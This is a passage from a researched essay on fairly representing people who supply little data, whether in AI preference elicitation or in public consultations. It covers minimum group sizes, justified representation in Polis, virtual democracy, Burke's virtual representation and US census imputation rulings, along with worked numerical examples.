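Only the last method includes most of the children in the two smallest groups, and it does so by no longer reporting on them separately. Suppose a combined group has 24 Hispanic pupils, of whom 18 pass a test, and six Native American pupils, of whom one passes. The school reports a pass rate of 63%, although the rate was 75% for Hispanic pupils and 17% for Native American pupils.

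Combining raters from different groups can hide even more, because the groups may have opposite preferences. Suppose a developer merges two small faiths, with 20 raters each, into "minority religions". In one faith, 80% of raters want a chatbot to suggest prayer, and in the other, 20% do. Merging them lowers the margin of error from 22 points to about 15, but the combined figure of 50% is 30 points off for each faith.

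Oregon limits the damage by using a combined group only when none of the separate groups in a school reaches the state's minimum of 20, so the combined figure never replaces a separate result. Delaware had used a combined group without reporting the separate ones, and Gordon writes that the federal government told the state to revise its plan. Developers could follow Oregon's rule and, as far as small numbers allow, check whether the groups they combine give similar answers.

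### Why guarantees for many groups need a minimum size

Checking a handful of groups can miss people who belong to several at once. A model might be accurate for women and for older people but not for older women. Computer scientists have therefore developed fairness guarantees, such as multicalibration, that cover very many overlapping groups. A developer can define 59,049 groups from ten yes/no characteristics, because each group's definition can require a "yes" for a characteristic, require a "no" or ignore it.

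The number of groups is less of an obstacle than their size. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure that the error rate she measures for every group is within 10 points of the truth. A standard bound says that this is certain to work if each group has at least

ln(2 × number of groups / 0.05) / (2 × 0.1²)

members in the data. That is about 185 members for one group and 734 for each of 59,049 groups. Checking tens of thousands of groups takes only four times as many members per group, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. But if the smallest group is 2% of the population, 734 members means about 37,000 people in total, and if it is 0.1%, about 734,000. With no minimum size, no finite amount of data would be enough.

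Some guarantees apply only to groups above a stated share of the population. Justified representation, a standard for fair collective decisions, also protects only groups above a certain size. Other guarantees cover every group but allow larger errors for smaller ones, for example by requiring that a group's error multiplied by its share of the population stay below 0.01. The error must then stay below 2 points for a group that makes up half the population, 10 points for a 10% group, and 100 points for a 1% group, so the 1% group gets no protection.

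Auditors set similar limits. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares how often models select people from different groups only if each group has at least 100 records. To compare error rates, it also requires at least 30 records with a positive outcome and 30 with a negative one. The minimums apply to records rather than individuals, so one comparison relies on 31 hospital stays by only 24 patients. Verdicts that met the minimums could still be unreliable. Of the 17 that were too close to call given the sample size, six changed when the researchers altered how the computer carried out the model's arithmetic, while none of the 43 clearer verdicts changed.

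## Can a collective decision be fair when each person answers only a few questions?

In a large public consultation, hardly anyone answers every question. When Taiwan used Polis to discuss ride-sharing, participants submitted 197 comments, but each person voted on an average of only 10.57, or about 5%. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) studies how an organiser can still choose a few comments that represent the participants fairly.

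Choosing the most popular comments can leave a large minority unrepresented. If 51% of participants approve one set of comments and 49% approve another, a short list of the most approved comments will come entirely from the first set. Polis has a second method, which groups participants with similar opinions and represents each group with comments that distinguish it from the others. Halpern and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee fair representation either.

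### What justified representation guarantees

Halpern and colleagues treat the task as electing a committee, with comments as the candidates. Their basic standard of fairness is justified representation. Suppose n people vote and the organiser selects k comments. If a group of at least n/k people all approve the same comment, at least one person in the group must approve one of the selected comments.

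Suppose 1,000 people vote and the organiser selects five comments, so n/k is 200. If 200 screen-reader users all approve the comment "Always describe images in words", at least one of them must approve something on the final list, though it need not be that comment. A group of 199 gets no guarantee, and a group of 300 with similar views gets none either unless at least 200 of them approve the same comment. The organiser doesn't need to know who uses a screen reader, because the standard covers every group of at least 200 people who all approve the same comment.

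The guarantee covers the group as a whole, so as many as 199 of its 200 members could approve nothing on the list. The same limit applies to larger groups, because 200 unrepresented supporters of the same comment would themselves be a group entitled to representation. If 500 people support a comment, at least 301 of them must approve something on the list.

Extended justified representation, a stronger standard, guarantees more to larger groups. For example, if 400 people approve the same two comments, at least one of them must approve at least two of the five selected.

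### Why fixed lists of questions fail

If the organiser decides in advance which comments each person will vote on, the selection can be unfair. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which the organiser must select two of three comments. Half the voters approve only comment 1, and the other half approve both comment 2 and comment 3. A fair selection must include comment 1, because otherwise half the voters get no comment they approve.

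Each comment has 50% support, so the organiser cannot tell from the totals which one to include. The organiser can find out only if the same people vote on at least two of the three. Someone who picks two comments at random will leave out comment 1 a third of the time.

With 197 comments there are 19,306 pairs, and the organiser doesn't know which ones matter. If each person votes on a random list of ten comments, any particular pair appears on about one list in 430. Larger selections create harder cases. When the organiser must select six comments, Halpern and colleagues construct seven comments that look identical unless the same people vote on three of them, and any particular set of three appears on about one list in 10,500.

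For some selection sizes, the number of lists needed provably grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments. Doubling the number of comments therefore multiplies this lower bound by 2,048.

### Choosing questions from earlier answers

An adaptive algorithm uses earlier votes to decide what to show next. Halpern and colleagues' version scores a selection by adding up points from each participant, who contributes 1 point for the first selected comment she approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. Because the points shrink, a comment adds most when it pleases people who have little on the list so far. The algorithm works as follows:

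1. Start with any k comments as a provisional selection.
2. Show each participant the whole provisional selection along with a few other comments, until enough people have voted on every comment.
3. Find the outside comment that would add most to the average score.
4. If it would add at least 1/k, swap it for the provisional comment that costs least to remove, and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

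In the three-comment example, suppose the algorithm starts with comments 2 and 3. Half the voters contribute 1.5 points and half contribute none, for an average of 0.75. Adding comment 1 would raise the average by 0.5, which equals 1/k, so the algorithm replaces comment 3 with comment 1. Everyone now approves one selected comment, so the average is 1.

The stopping rule guarantees justified representation. If n/k people approved a common comment but nothing in the selection, adding that comment would earn a full point from each of them and raise the average by at least 1/k, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

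### How many people the guarantee requires

Halpern and colleagues first work out how many lists the algorithm needs if the whole population answers each one. With m comments and t votes per list, where t must be larger than k, the number is at most

⌈(m − k) / (t − k)⌉ × k² × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For a discussion like Taiwan's, with ten votes per list and five selected comments, that is about 2,230 lists.

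In reality only one person answers each list, so the algorithm must estimate the population's views from a sample. The bound then grows in proportion to m k⁶ log k log m, instead of m k² log k. With the constants from the proof, it could take about 13 billion participants to be 95% sure of the full guarantee in the Taiwanese example. Protecting only groups of at least 40% of voters, instead of 20%, would lower this to about 38 million.

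These figures cover the worst case, and the algorithm did much better on real discussions. Halpern and colleagues tested a version that needs fewer votes because it reuses old ones, shows promising comments more often and makes each swap as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They used 13 Polis datasets with up to 1,000 participants and between 31 and 1,719 comments, and had each participant vote on 20 comments. In 83% of cases, the final selection passed a test that guarantees extended justified representation. In the rest, the guarantee still held for groups at least a third larger than the standard requires. Selecting the most approved comments failed the same test in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote.

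The experiment probably makes the task look easier than it is. Real participants had left most votes blank, so the researchers filled the gaps using a model based on shared voting patterns. They then treated the results as people's true opinions, so people whose views don't fit those patterns were largely missing from the test. Each simulated participant also cast about twice as many votes as the average participant in Taiwan.

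The algorithm also has practical drawbacks. The organiser must control which comments people see, and comments that arrive late may get too few votes for the guarantee to cover them. Early participants also influence what later ones can vote on, which a fixed list of comments would avoid.

### Representation and bridging

Many platforms favour comments that people in opposing groups approve, an approach known as bridging. Polis scores each comment by multiplying its approval rates in the different opinion groups, while Remesh, another consultation platform, uses the comment's lowest approval rate in any group.

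Bridging can conflict with justified representation. Suppose there are two camps of 500 people. In each camp, 100 moderates approve the same five compromise comments, and the other 400 people approve only their own camp's comments. Each compromise comment has 20% approval in both camps, while a camp's own comment has 80% in that camp and 0% in the other. Bridging selects the five compromises, so 800 people approve none of the selected comments. Justified representation would require one of each camp's own comments, which leaves room for three compromises.

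In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) combine the two aims by choosing the highest-scoring comments that together satisfy justified representation. They selected eight comments for each of ten questions about campus protests, using data from Remesh sessions with about 300 participants each. The table shows the results for three ways of scoring comments.

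| What the score rewards | People with no approved comment, score alone | With justified representation | Score given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | About 5% |
| Lowest approval among left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | About 6% |
| Respectful, curious or well-reasoned language, as judged by a text classifier | 4% | 2% | About 15% |

Representation was easy to achieve here because one or two popular comments always satisfied the standard. But the standard can require little, since the other six comments could all please the same people.

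Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, therefore test a stricter version, balanced justified representation, in which each selected comment must represent an equal share of participants. They also add a rule against selecting near-duplicates. On two controversial questions from the same Remesh data, this combination usually left the fewest people unrepresented when two or three comments were selected. Selecting the most approved comments did no better than choosing at random. Bridging found the comments with the broadest support, but it required data on participants' political leanings. No method was best on every measure, and for somewhat larger selections, maximising variety could represent more people than either standard alone.

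Both studies relied on predicted votes. Remesh asks participants to vote on a few comments and estimates the probability that they would approve each of the others. The researchers counted any probability above 50% as approval, so some of the people they describe as represented may dislike every selected comment. Hafid and colleagues found similar results in complete voting data from a British citizens' assembly, which makes the comparison between methods more credible.

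Sparse votes cause a further problem for Polis, which must sort people into opinion groups before it can measure bridging. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues took complete approval votes from two French presidential elections and deleted some of them. Polis's ranking became noticeably less accurate once fewer than half the votes remained. When the deletions imitated the way Polis chooses which comments to show, its ranking at low voting rates tended to run opposite to the one from complete data. In the median public Polis dataset, participants cast only 15.5% of the possible votes.

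Blair and colleagues propose measuring bridging without fixed groups. To score a comment, they split people by whether they approve of another comment and check how much support the first comment has on both sides. They repeat this for every other comment and average the results. The rankings stayed stable as more votes were missing, probably because no single split had much effect on a comment's score. The method still needs some people to vote on both comments in each pair, so it cannot use a vote from someone who votes only once.

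### Voting with predicted preferences

An organiser could instead predict each person's missing votes and use the predictions to hold an election. Researchers call this method virtual democracy. It suits decisions that are too frequent or too urgent to put to a vote.

An early example, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), used data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car should spare if its brakes failed. The researchers used 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, or about 14 each. They described each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of children or whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and estimated the weight each person gave each feature. They then averaged everyone's weights into a single model, because a car could not run 1.3 million models in an emergency.

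Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that fourteen answers may not be enough to estimate 23 weights. In a simpler simulation with 20 voters and ten features, elections using the estimated models chose the same winner as elections using the true preferences 84.3% of the time when each voter made 30 comparisons, and 92.4% of the time when each made 100. For people with few answers, they point to later work that assumes people's weights come from a common distribution. This improved predictions on the Moral Machine data, but it is a form of shrinkage, so it makes people with few answers look more typical.

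The averaged model chose the same outcome as an election among the individual models in 98.2% of choices between two outcomes and 95.1% of choices among ten. Averaging therefore lost little information from the individual models, but these figures don't measure whether those models described people correctly.

WeBuildAI, a system for distributing donated food, used much more data from each of far fewer people. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues developed it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that decides which organisation receives each donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom made up to 100 comparisons. The models of these voters predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly. For each donation, the system used each voter's model to rank hundreds of possible recipients, then combined the rankings.

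### Which voting rules tolerate prediction errors

In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) asked which voting rules would give the same result with predicted rankings as with people's true ones. They proved that the Borda count is reliable when the options' true scores are far enough apart. This rule, which standard reward modelling follows, gives 4 points to the first of five ranked options, 3 to the second and so on down to 0.

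They also proved that rules based on majority contests between pairs of options, including the Kemeny, Copeland, Schulze and ranked-pairs rules, can fail even when the true majorities are large. Suppose 55 people rank five options A, B, C, D, E, and 45 rank them B, C, D, E, A. A model is most likely to confuse options that a person ranks close together, so suppose it swaps A and B for 11 of the 55 and makes no other mistakes.

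| Comparison of A and B | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A wins, 55 to 45 | B wins, 56 to 44 |
| Borda points | B leads, 345 to 220 | B leads, 356 to 209 |

The majority result flips because nearly all the mistakes favour B. The 45 people who prefer B rank A last, so the model seldom mispredicts which of the two they prefer. The Borda count gives the same answer both times, but it rejects the option that 55% of people rank first. Its tolerance of prediction errors is therefore a good reason to use it only if its answer would also be acceptable with perfect information.

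*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) tested how well voting rules find statements that no group has a strong claim to block, given its size. Among the standard rules, the Borda count did best and plurality voting, which counts only first choices, did worst.

Kahng and colleagues' proof assumes that the models are equally accurate for everyone and that mistakes about different people are independent, so they tend to cancel out. Both assumptions may fail when some people answer much less than others. Suppose 45 people who answer often prefer A, and 55 who answer little prefer B. If the models learn mostly from the first group and wrongly assign its preference to ten people in the second, A wins by 55 to 45. Recruiting a million people in the same proportions would not correct the result under any voting rule, because the mistakes all favor A.

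Later work has tried to preserve differences between voters that averaging removes. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses the Moral Machine data to build one model for each country, then treats the countries as voters under rules that give them proportional influence over a series of decisions. Pooling by country gives each model more data and improves predictions, but it loses the views of a person who disagrees with most of her compatriots. The paper warns that its results do not show that such models are ready to automate moral decisions.

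### What each method asks of someone who answers little

With adaptive questioning, each person answers a modest number of questions in every consultation. Virtual democracy requires more answers from each person at the start, but can then make any number of decisions without further questions.

| | Adaptive questioning | Virtual democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from each person | 20 votes in the tests | About 14 comparisons for the Moral Machine, up to about 100 for food donations |
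| New decisions | Need new votes | Use the existing models |
| Questions a person did not answer | Stay blank | Filled by prediction |
| What protects a small group | Enough members voting on the right comments | Accurate models of its members |

Adaptive questioning also requires a minimum number of votes. To select five comments, the basic algorithm needs each person to vote on those five and at least one more. Dina, who cast only four votes on Polis, would fall short. The more efficient version can make some use of incomplete answers, but Dina's representation still depends mainly on other people who share her views and vote on more comments. If people with her views tend to give up early, the algorithm will underestimate their numbers, and a group that makes up 20% of the population may cast less than 20% of the votes.

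Virtual democracy would give Dina a complete ballot with the same weight as anyone else's, but most of that ballot would be predicted from other people's answers. If 200 people like her support a comment that most participants reject, the models could predict that all 200 reject it too. The predicted ballots would then contain no such group for the election to represent, even under a rule that satisfies justified representation. Halpern and colleagues similarly warn that filling in missing votes is unlikely to allow guarantees like theirs.

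An organiser could combine the methods by using predictions to decide which comments to test and counting only real votes in the final selection. The people who vote on each comment should still be a random sample, since showing it only to its predicted supporters would exaggerate its support. This would save participants from voting on unpromising comments. A wrong prediction about Dina could delay a comment she supports, but it would not count as a vote against that comment.

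## Is a person represented by an estimate of their views?

Suppose a model correctly predicts all 96 votes that Dina never cast on Polis. An organiser who counts those predictions will get the same result as if she had cast the votes herself. People could still dispute whether the predictions represent her, because political theorists expect more of a representative than an accurate description.

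### What it means to represent someone

Freire, Önnudóttir and colleagues, in *Elgar Encyclopedia of Political Representation*, distinguish two meanings of "represent". A picture or a map represents something by depicting it, while a lawyer or a member of parliament represents people by acting on their behalf. An estimate of someone's views is a depiction, and it contributes to the second kind of representation only if somebody uses it to act for that person. An analyst who uses an accurate estimate of Ben's tastes only to sell advertising is not acting for Ben.

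Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the most influential modern study of the subject, distinguishes four views of representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises them in its entry *Political Representation*. The last column applies them to Dina.

| View | Question | Dina's predicted ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Formalistic | Did people authorise the representative, and can they hold the representative to account? | She did not authorise it and cannot withdraw it |
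| Descriptive | Does the representative resemble them? | Yes, if the predictions are right |
| Symbolic | Do they accept the representative as standing for them? | Nobody has asked her |
| Substantive | Does the representative act in their interests? | Depends on what the organiser does with it |

Correct predictions make the ballot resemble Dina's opinions, but they don't show that she consented to it or give her any control over it. Pitkin held that representatives must act in people's interests and stay responsive to them, which means explaining themselves when those people object. By that standard, Dina must at least be able to see how the organiser has filled in her ballot and complain about it.

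### Virtual representation

Eighteenth-century Britain had something similar to the predicted ballot, called virtual representation. Birmingham elected no members of parliament, but defenders of the system argued that members for other trading towns looked after its interests. *A Letter from the Right Hon. Edmund Burke* (1792) defines virtual representation as "a communion of interests" and a sympathy of feeling between a group of people and those who act in their name without being elected by them. Burke thought it often worked better than election, because voters can choose badly but people who share an interest seldom mistake it.

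Burke held, however, that virtual representation could not last long unless it rested on some actual representation. He was writing about Irish Catholics, whom the law then barred from voting. Birmingham's merchants could rely on merchants elsewhere who had the vote, but no Catholic in Ireland could vote, so no member of the Irish parliament depended on Catholic voters. According to VoegelinView's *The True Sense of the People*, Burke also rejected virtual representation as an answer to the American colonists.

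The Maryland lawyer Daniel Dulany added in 1765 that English voters had a reason to resist a tax on an English town without a vote, because the tax would usually fall on them as well. A tax on America would fall on no English voter, and might even lower the taxes voters paid at home.

When a model predicts Dina's votes from those of similar people, it relies on virtual representation. This works only if some people like her actually vote and the outcome affects them as it affects her. Ines, who uses a screen reader, may match a sighted rater in age, job and politics, but he loses nothing if a chatbot stops describing images, so his answers are a poor substitute for hers.

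*Rethinking Representation* (Mansbridge, 2003) examines surrogate representation, a modern idea related to Burke's. A gay legislator, for example, may speak for gay people in other districts whose own representatives ignore them. Those people can't vote her out, so the usual test of whether voters can hold their own representative to account doesn't apply. Mansbridge proposes judging the whole legislature by whether it includes conflicting interests in fair proportion and hears the perspectives that matter to a decision.

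Predicted ballots might pass that test. If 20% of participants share an outlook and 20% of the ballots reflect it, the outlook has its fair share of the vote even if the model is wrong about some of the people who hold it. The test is reasonable for an organiser who wants a fair result overall, but it doesn't protect Dina where she disagrees with the people the model classes as similar to her.

### Equal counting and equal influence

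People with equal votes can have unequal influence. If three members of a five-person committee always vote together, the other two never change a result, even though all five votes count equally.

Predicted ballots can create a less visible inequality in influence. Suppose 10 of the 40 participants under 30 vote in a consultation, and 50 of the 60 older participants do. The organiser fills in the missing ballots using the votes of people in the same age group, then counts all 100 ballots equally. On average, each young voter determines four ballots and each older voter determines 1.2. The 30 young people who did not vote have no influence, although the published total includes a ballot for each of them.

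The organiser can defend using the predictions because, without them, young people would cast 17% of the ballots while making up 40% of the participants. Pollsters routinely weight their samples for the same reason, but they disclose that ten young people answered and that each counts as four. An organiser who reports only the 100 ballots conceals how few people voted, and should publish that number too.

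### The case that an estimate can represent someone

Elected politicians rarely ask constituents about each decision, so they guess what constituents want. A model trained on a constituent's own answers might predict her views better, and providing those answers would take less of her time than voting on every question. In Taiwan's ride-sharing discussion, participants cast ten or eleven votes on average, out of 197 comments. If reading a comment and voting on it takes ten seconds, that is less than two minutes, while voting on all 197 would take 33. Most people will not give half an hour to every consultation that affects them, so organisers who count only those who do leave decisions to people with spare time and strong opinions.

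Some people cannot take part. A patient recovering from a stroke may be unable to read or type for months, while the hospital decides how its chatbot should talk to patients like her. If the hospital leaves her out, the rules will suit the patients who could answer. An estimate based on her earlier answers, or on the answers of patients who later recovered, at least gives her likely views some weight.

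The usual reply to the argument from accuracy is that nobody would cancel an election because pollsters could predict the winner. Besides picking a winner, an election authorises that person and lets voters change their minds at the last moment. Accuracy is also normally reported as an average across people, which can hide large errors for some of them. Shrinkage pulls estimates towards the average preference, so the people whose preferences are furthest from it tend to get the worst estimates, and they are often the people with most reason to want a vote of their own.

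Prediction is also weakest on new questions. Mansbridge's earlier article *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* answers with a qualified yes, partly because some interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that they have not been on the political agenda for long and neither parties nor voters have settled positions on them. A legislator who shares her constituents' experience can notice how a new proposal would affect them, but a model has only old answers, which may reveal little about a question that nobody has yet thought through. People also form opinions by considering a question, and someone whose ballot is complete before she sees it has less reason to consider the question.

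These replies are weak in the case of the stroke patient, who cannot vote or reconsider anything for now. The realistic alternative to an estimate is a relative or advocate, who must also guess what she would want. It would probably be best to use both, since an advocate can argue with the hospital and an estimate may reveal where the advocate is mistaking their own views for hers. The case for estimates is much weaker when the organiser could have asked the person directly.

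### The case that it cannot

The strongest objection concerns the model's standing to represent Dina more than its accuracy. She never appointed the model and cannot dismiss it. She may not know that her predicted ballot exists, and so may be unable to correct it. The 96 predicted votes are derived largely from other people's opinions, so the organiser is counting those opinions again under her name. If she holds an unusual view, her predicted ballot may strengthen the majority she disagrees with, whereas leaving those votes blank would not.

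Defenders of estimates can answer much of this by changing the procedure. An organiser could ask people in advance whether they want predictions to fill the gaps in their ballots, then show them the result and let them change or withdraw it. Someone who agrees to this has authorised the ballot much as a shareholder authorises a proxy. It is also common for other people's opinions to settle matters on someone's behalf, as every citizen who stays at home on election day accepts.

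Checking an estimate can take about as long as voting, though. If the model gets 90 of Dina's 96 missing votes right, she would still have to read all 96 comments to find the six mistakes. An organiser can reduce the work by showing her only the predictions that are least certain or most likely to affect the result. But a model can also assign high confidence to wrong predictions about unusual people, and this selection would miss those errors. People who give few answers are also probably the least likely to return and check a profile, so a right to correct an estimate helps a motivated person like Rosa more than someone who has already lost interest. The organiser should not treat silence as consent when someone never responds.

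### The US census as a test

American courts have decided when the government may use estimates for people it failed to reach. The Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" every ten years to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states. The Census Bureau has always missed some residents, and it misses children, renters and some minorities more often than others.

For the 2000 census, the bureau planned to correct this by sampling. It expected 67% of households to return their forms. In each census tract, an area of about 4,000 people, it would then visit a random sample of the homes that had not responded until it had data on 90% of all homes, and use the visited homes to estimate the last 10%. Afterwards it would survey about 750,000 homes nationwide and use the results to adjust the count for groups defined by features such as race, age and whether people rented.

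In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. United States House of Representatives* (1999), five of the nine justices held that federal law prohibits sampling for dividing House seats among the states. They did not decide whether the Constitution also prohibits it. The same law requires the Census Bureau to use sampling, where feasible, for its other statistics, such as those on housing and unemployment, so Congress had in effect accepted samples for describing the population but not for distributing political power.

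Justice Scalia, who agreed with the result, argued that a headcount may be the most accurate method that leaves little room for partisan manipulation. With other methods, a party that controls Congress could choose whichever expert-approved technique gave it more seats. He did not claim that a headcount is always more accurate. Justice Breyer, who would have allowed the plan, pointed out that the allocation of seats depends on how evenly errors are spread across states. Suppose two states with 6 million and 4 million people share ten seats. If the census misses 20% of people in both, they still get six and four seats. If it misses 20% in the smaller state alone, that state loses a seat.

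Three years later, in *Utah v. Evans* (2002), the Court approved a different kind of estimate. After posting forms and making several visits, the bureau still didn't know whether some addresses were homes, whether anyone lived there or how many people did. It filled each gap by copying the details of the nearest similar home that had also failed to return its form but that officials had counted another way. This imputation added 1,172,144 people, or 0.42% of the population. Because it raised North Carolina's count by 0.4% and Utah's by only 0.2%, it moved one House seat from Utah to North Carolina.

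The government used a library to explain how imputation differs from sampling. A librarian samples by counting the books on every tenth shelf and multiplying by ten. To impute, the librarian counts every book and, on finding a gap on a shelf, works out how many borrowed books would fill it. Five justices held that imputation was constitutional in the circumstances, which they listed. The table compares those circumstances with a hypothetical case in which an organiser predicts all the missing votes in Taiwan's Polis discussion.

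| What the Court relied on | 2000 census | Predicted votes in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Officials had made every effort to reach people | Forms, then several visits | Participants stopped whenever they liked |
| The method was inference, without statistical sampling | Filled gaps left after an attempt to count everyone | Would also fill individual gaps |
| Inference covered a tiny share of the total | 0.4% of residents | About 95% of possible votes |
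| The alternative was far less accurate | Recording an uncertain home as having no residents | Leaving a vote blank, which makes no claim about it |
| Manipulation was very unlikely | Officials could not easily predict which states would gain | Organisers could compare several models' results before choosing one |

Predicting the missing votes clearly meets only one of the five conditions. An organiser could come closer to meeting all five by asking people who stopped early to vote on more, then predicting only the few votes still missing.

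The dissenting opinions raise problems that also apply to AI. Justice O'Connor thought imputation was a form of sampling. She added that the bureau had aimed to improve the national total, and that nobody had cited a study showing imputation made the division between states more accurate. A developer who reports higher average accuracy, but not how errors fall on different groups, likewise leaves open whether the system represents each group more accurately. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Kennedy, thought the Constitution rules out estimates altogether. He was most troubled by addresses the bureau admitted it knew nothing about, some of which might not have been homes.

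In September 2025, Florida congressman Byron Donalds, two political groups from the state and some of their officers sued over the statistical methods in the 2020 census. Their appeal reached the U.S. Supreme Court in August 2026. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Department of Justice cites *Utah v. Evans* as having approved limited imputation, but it asks the Court to reject the appeal by arguing that the challengers lack standing and sued too late.

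### Where the census comparison fails

A headcount does not require anyone's opinions. When the bureau adds two residents to a house in North Carolina, the state gains a slightly stronger claim to seats in Congress, and the people who actually live in the house can still vote for any candidate. A predicted ballot goes much further because it decides the person's vote. The census would be comparable only if the bureau guessed which party a household that didn't respond supported and cast its votes, which neither ruling comes close to allowing.

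Recording an occupied house as empty is a factual error, so almost any sensible guess improves on it. But leaving Dina's vote blank is accurate, since she did not vote. The blank becomes misleading only if the organiser then treats the people who voted as if they were everyone.

Officials can also check a headcount by sending someone back to the house. Dina's neighbours may know how many people live with her, but they cannot say with authority how she would vote on 96 comments about ride-sharing.

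Developers can still borrow one detail from the bureau's method. The bureau copied information from homes that had also ignored the form, which were probably more like the missing homes than those that replied at once. To estimate the views of people who stopped after four answers, a developer could rely on people who stopped early and came back after a reminder, instead of on the most enthusiastic raters.

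### Three duties that conflict

A developer who wants to treat people fairly could adopt any of three rules:

- **The same rule for everyone.** Each person gets the same number of questions and the same treatment of her answers.
- **Equal errors.** Estimates are equally accurate, on average, for members of each group.
- **An equal chance to be learned.** If a person differs from her group's average, the system picks up the same share of that difference whichever group she belongs to.

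All three sound like equality, but they can require different things. Suppose a company estimates how much religious content people want, and shrinks each person's estimate toward the average of her group. Views differ less in the first group, where the variance between people is 0.25, than in the second, where it is 0.5. The noise in a single answer has a variance of 1 in both groups. The company has 12 questions to split between each pair of users, one from each group.

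With n answers from a person, and a variance of t² between members of her group, the formulas for shrinkage give

expected squared error = 1 / (1/t² + n)

share of her difference detected = n / (n + 1/t²)

| Duty | Questions (first group, second group) | Expected squared error | Share of a difference detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule | 6 and 6 | 0.100 and 0.125 | 60% and 75% |
| Equal errors | 5 and 7 | 0.111 and 0.111 | 56% and 78% |
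| Equal chance to be learned | 8 and 4 | 0.083 and 0.167 | 67% and 67% |

The company must ask more questions in the divided group to equalise errors, because the group average is a poor guide to any one member there. But it must ask more in the united group to equalise people's chances of having their views learned, because estimates there are pulled more strongly toward the group average. No split of the 12 questions satisfies more than one of the three duties. If the groups were equally varied, six questions each would satisfy all three.

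Munir and colleagues describe a similar tension using two Sanskrit terms for justice. *Niti* is fairness through consistent rules and institutions, and *nyaya* is fairness judged by what happens to people. They argue that data annotation favours *niti* because it treats raters as interchangeable and relies on a standard procedure to produce a fair dataset. The example partly supports their argument, since identical treatment left the second group with errors 25% larger. But judging by outcomes does not settle the matter, because equal errors and an equal chance to be learned are both outcomes, and in the example they conflict.

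Another drawback of equal errors is that a company can achieve them by increasing one group's error. Starting from six questions for each group, it could ask the first group only four. Both errors would then be 0.125, and nobody would be better off. Setting a maximum error avoids this. If the company promises that no group's error will exceed 0.125, it needs only ten of its 12 questions, four for the first group and six for the second. It can use the other two to follow up on answers that look unusual.

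The right duty also depends on the purpose. When people vote on a shared rule, treating everyone the same is hard to improve on, because any other scheme lets the developer's beliefs about groups determine how much say people get. When a chatbot gives medical information, limiting errors matters more, because a wrong estimate can hurt someone. An equal chance of having one's views learned matters most to people like Miriam, the religious user who wants secular condolences, because a model can easily mistake them for typical members of their group.

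### Can protection against manipulation justify a minimum?

Scalia's argument about the census, that a less accurate method can be the better choice if it is harder to abuse, offers some support for minimum-data rules. But he worried about abuse by the people who run the count, whereas the usual defence of a minimum concerns abuse by participants, such as someone with hundreds of fake accounts.

The two dangers call for different safeguards, and a minimum can make the first one worse. O'Connor observed that when imputation would change the result, deciding whether to use it is an opportunity for manipulation. Setting a minimum creates the same opportunity, because an organiser who can see that a minimum of seven votes favours one side and five favours the other can decide the result by choosing between them. Organisers should therefore fix the minimum before they see any results.

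A minimum number of ratings is a poor defence against outside manipulation, because a script can supply ten ratings far more easily than a person can. Checking once that each account belongs to a real person would be more effective against fake accounts, and would let someone who gave only three sincere ratings count. That check would be harder for people who lack documents or fear giving their names, so an organiser could let participants choose between verifying their identity and giving more ratings.

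A minimum is easiest to justify when there is real evidence of manipulation, no alternative is easier on honest people, and the organiser publishes the results with and without the people the minimum excludes. If the two results agree, the exclusion has at least done little damage to the decision. If they differ, the organiser has to show that the excluded answers were fraudulent before discarding them, because silencing a real minority would probably change the results too.

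### Who should bear the burden of more data

Rosa needs to give more answers than a typical user to get an equally accurate estimate. How many she needs depends partly on the developer's choice of model and questions, and partly on how many other people share her views, which she cannot change. These factors count against the argument that the extra answers are her responsibility because she benefits from them.

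Under its plan for the 2000 census, the Census Bureau would do extra work in areas where fewer people responded. In a tract where 800 of 1,000 homes returned the form, officials would visit 100 of the rest to reach 90% coverage. Where only 400 returned it, they would visit 500 to reach the same coverage, and residents would not have to answer more questions than anyone else. A developer could likewise spend more on groups whose members answer least, by sending reminders, translating questions and paying people for their time.

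Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan make a related argument about automated decisions in *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022). A rule that is right 95% of the time is still wrong for some people, often through no fault of theirs. Cen and Raghavan hold that a decision-maker should not presume that an accurate rule suits a particular person. Before applying the rule, the decision-maker must take reasonable care to check that she is not an exception, and must take more care when a mistake could do more harm. This includes considering how far the rule takes account of the individual and how uncertain its result is for her.

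For Rosa, this would require little when a chatbot picks a tone for a birthday message, and more when it answers a question about grief. If the chatbot has only two answers from her, its estimate of her is very uncertain, so it could ask one question before replying. Checking for exceptions takes a lot of work, and almost everyone is unusual in some respect, so Cen and Raghavan would match the effort to the risk. Trivial cases would then need little checking. The right protects only people about whom somebody is making a decision, so Rosa's claim to a say in rules for all users has to rest on something else.

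Developers who ask unusual people for more answers should be careful how they pay them. Munir and colleagues report that data workers in insecure jobs often give the answers they think a client wants, because they risk losing income if they don't. If a company pays Rosa for 50 extra answers but rejects those that depart from the consensus, it will get 50 answers that repeat the majority's opinion.

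### What developers owe people who withhold data

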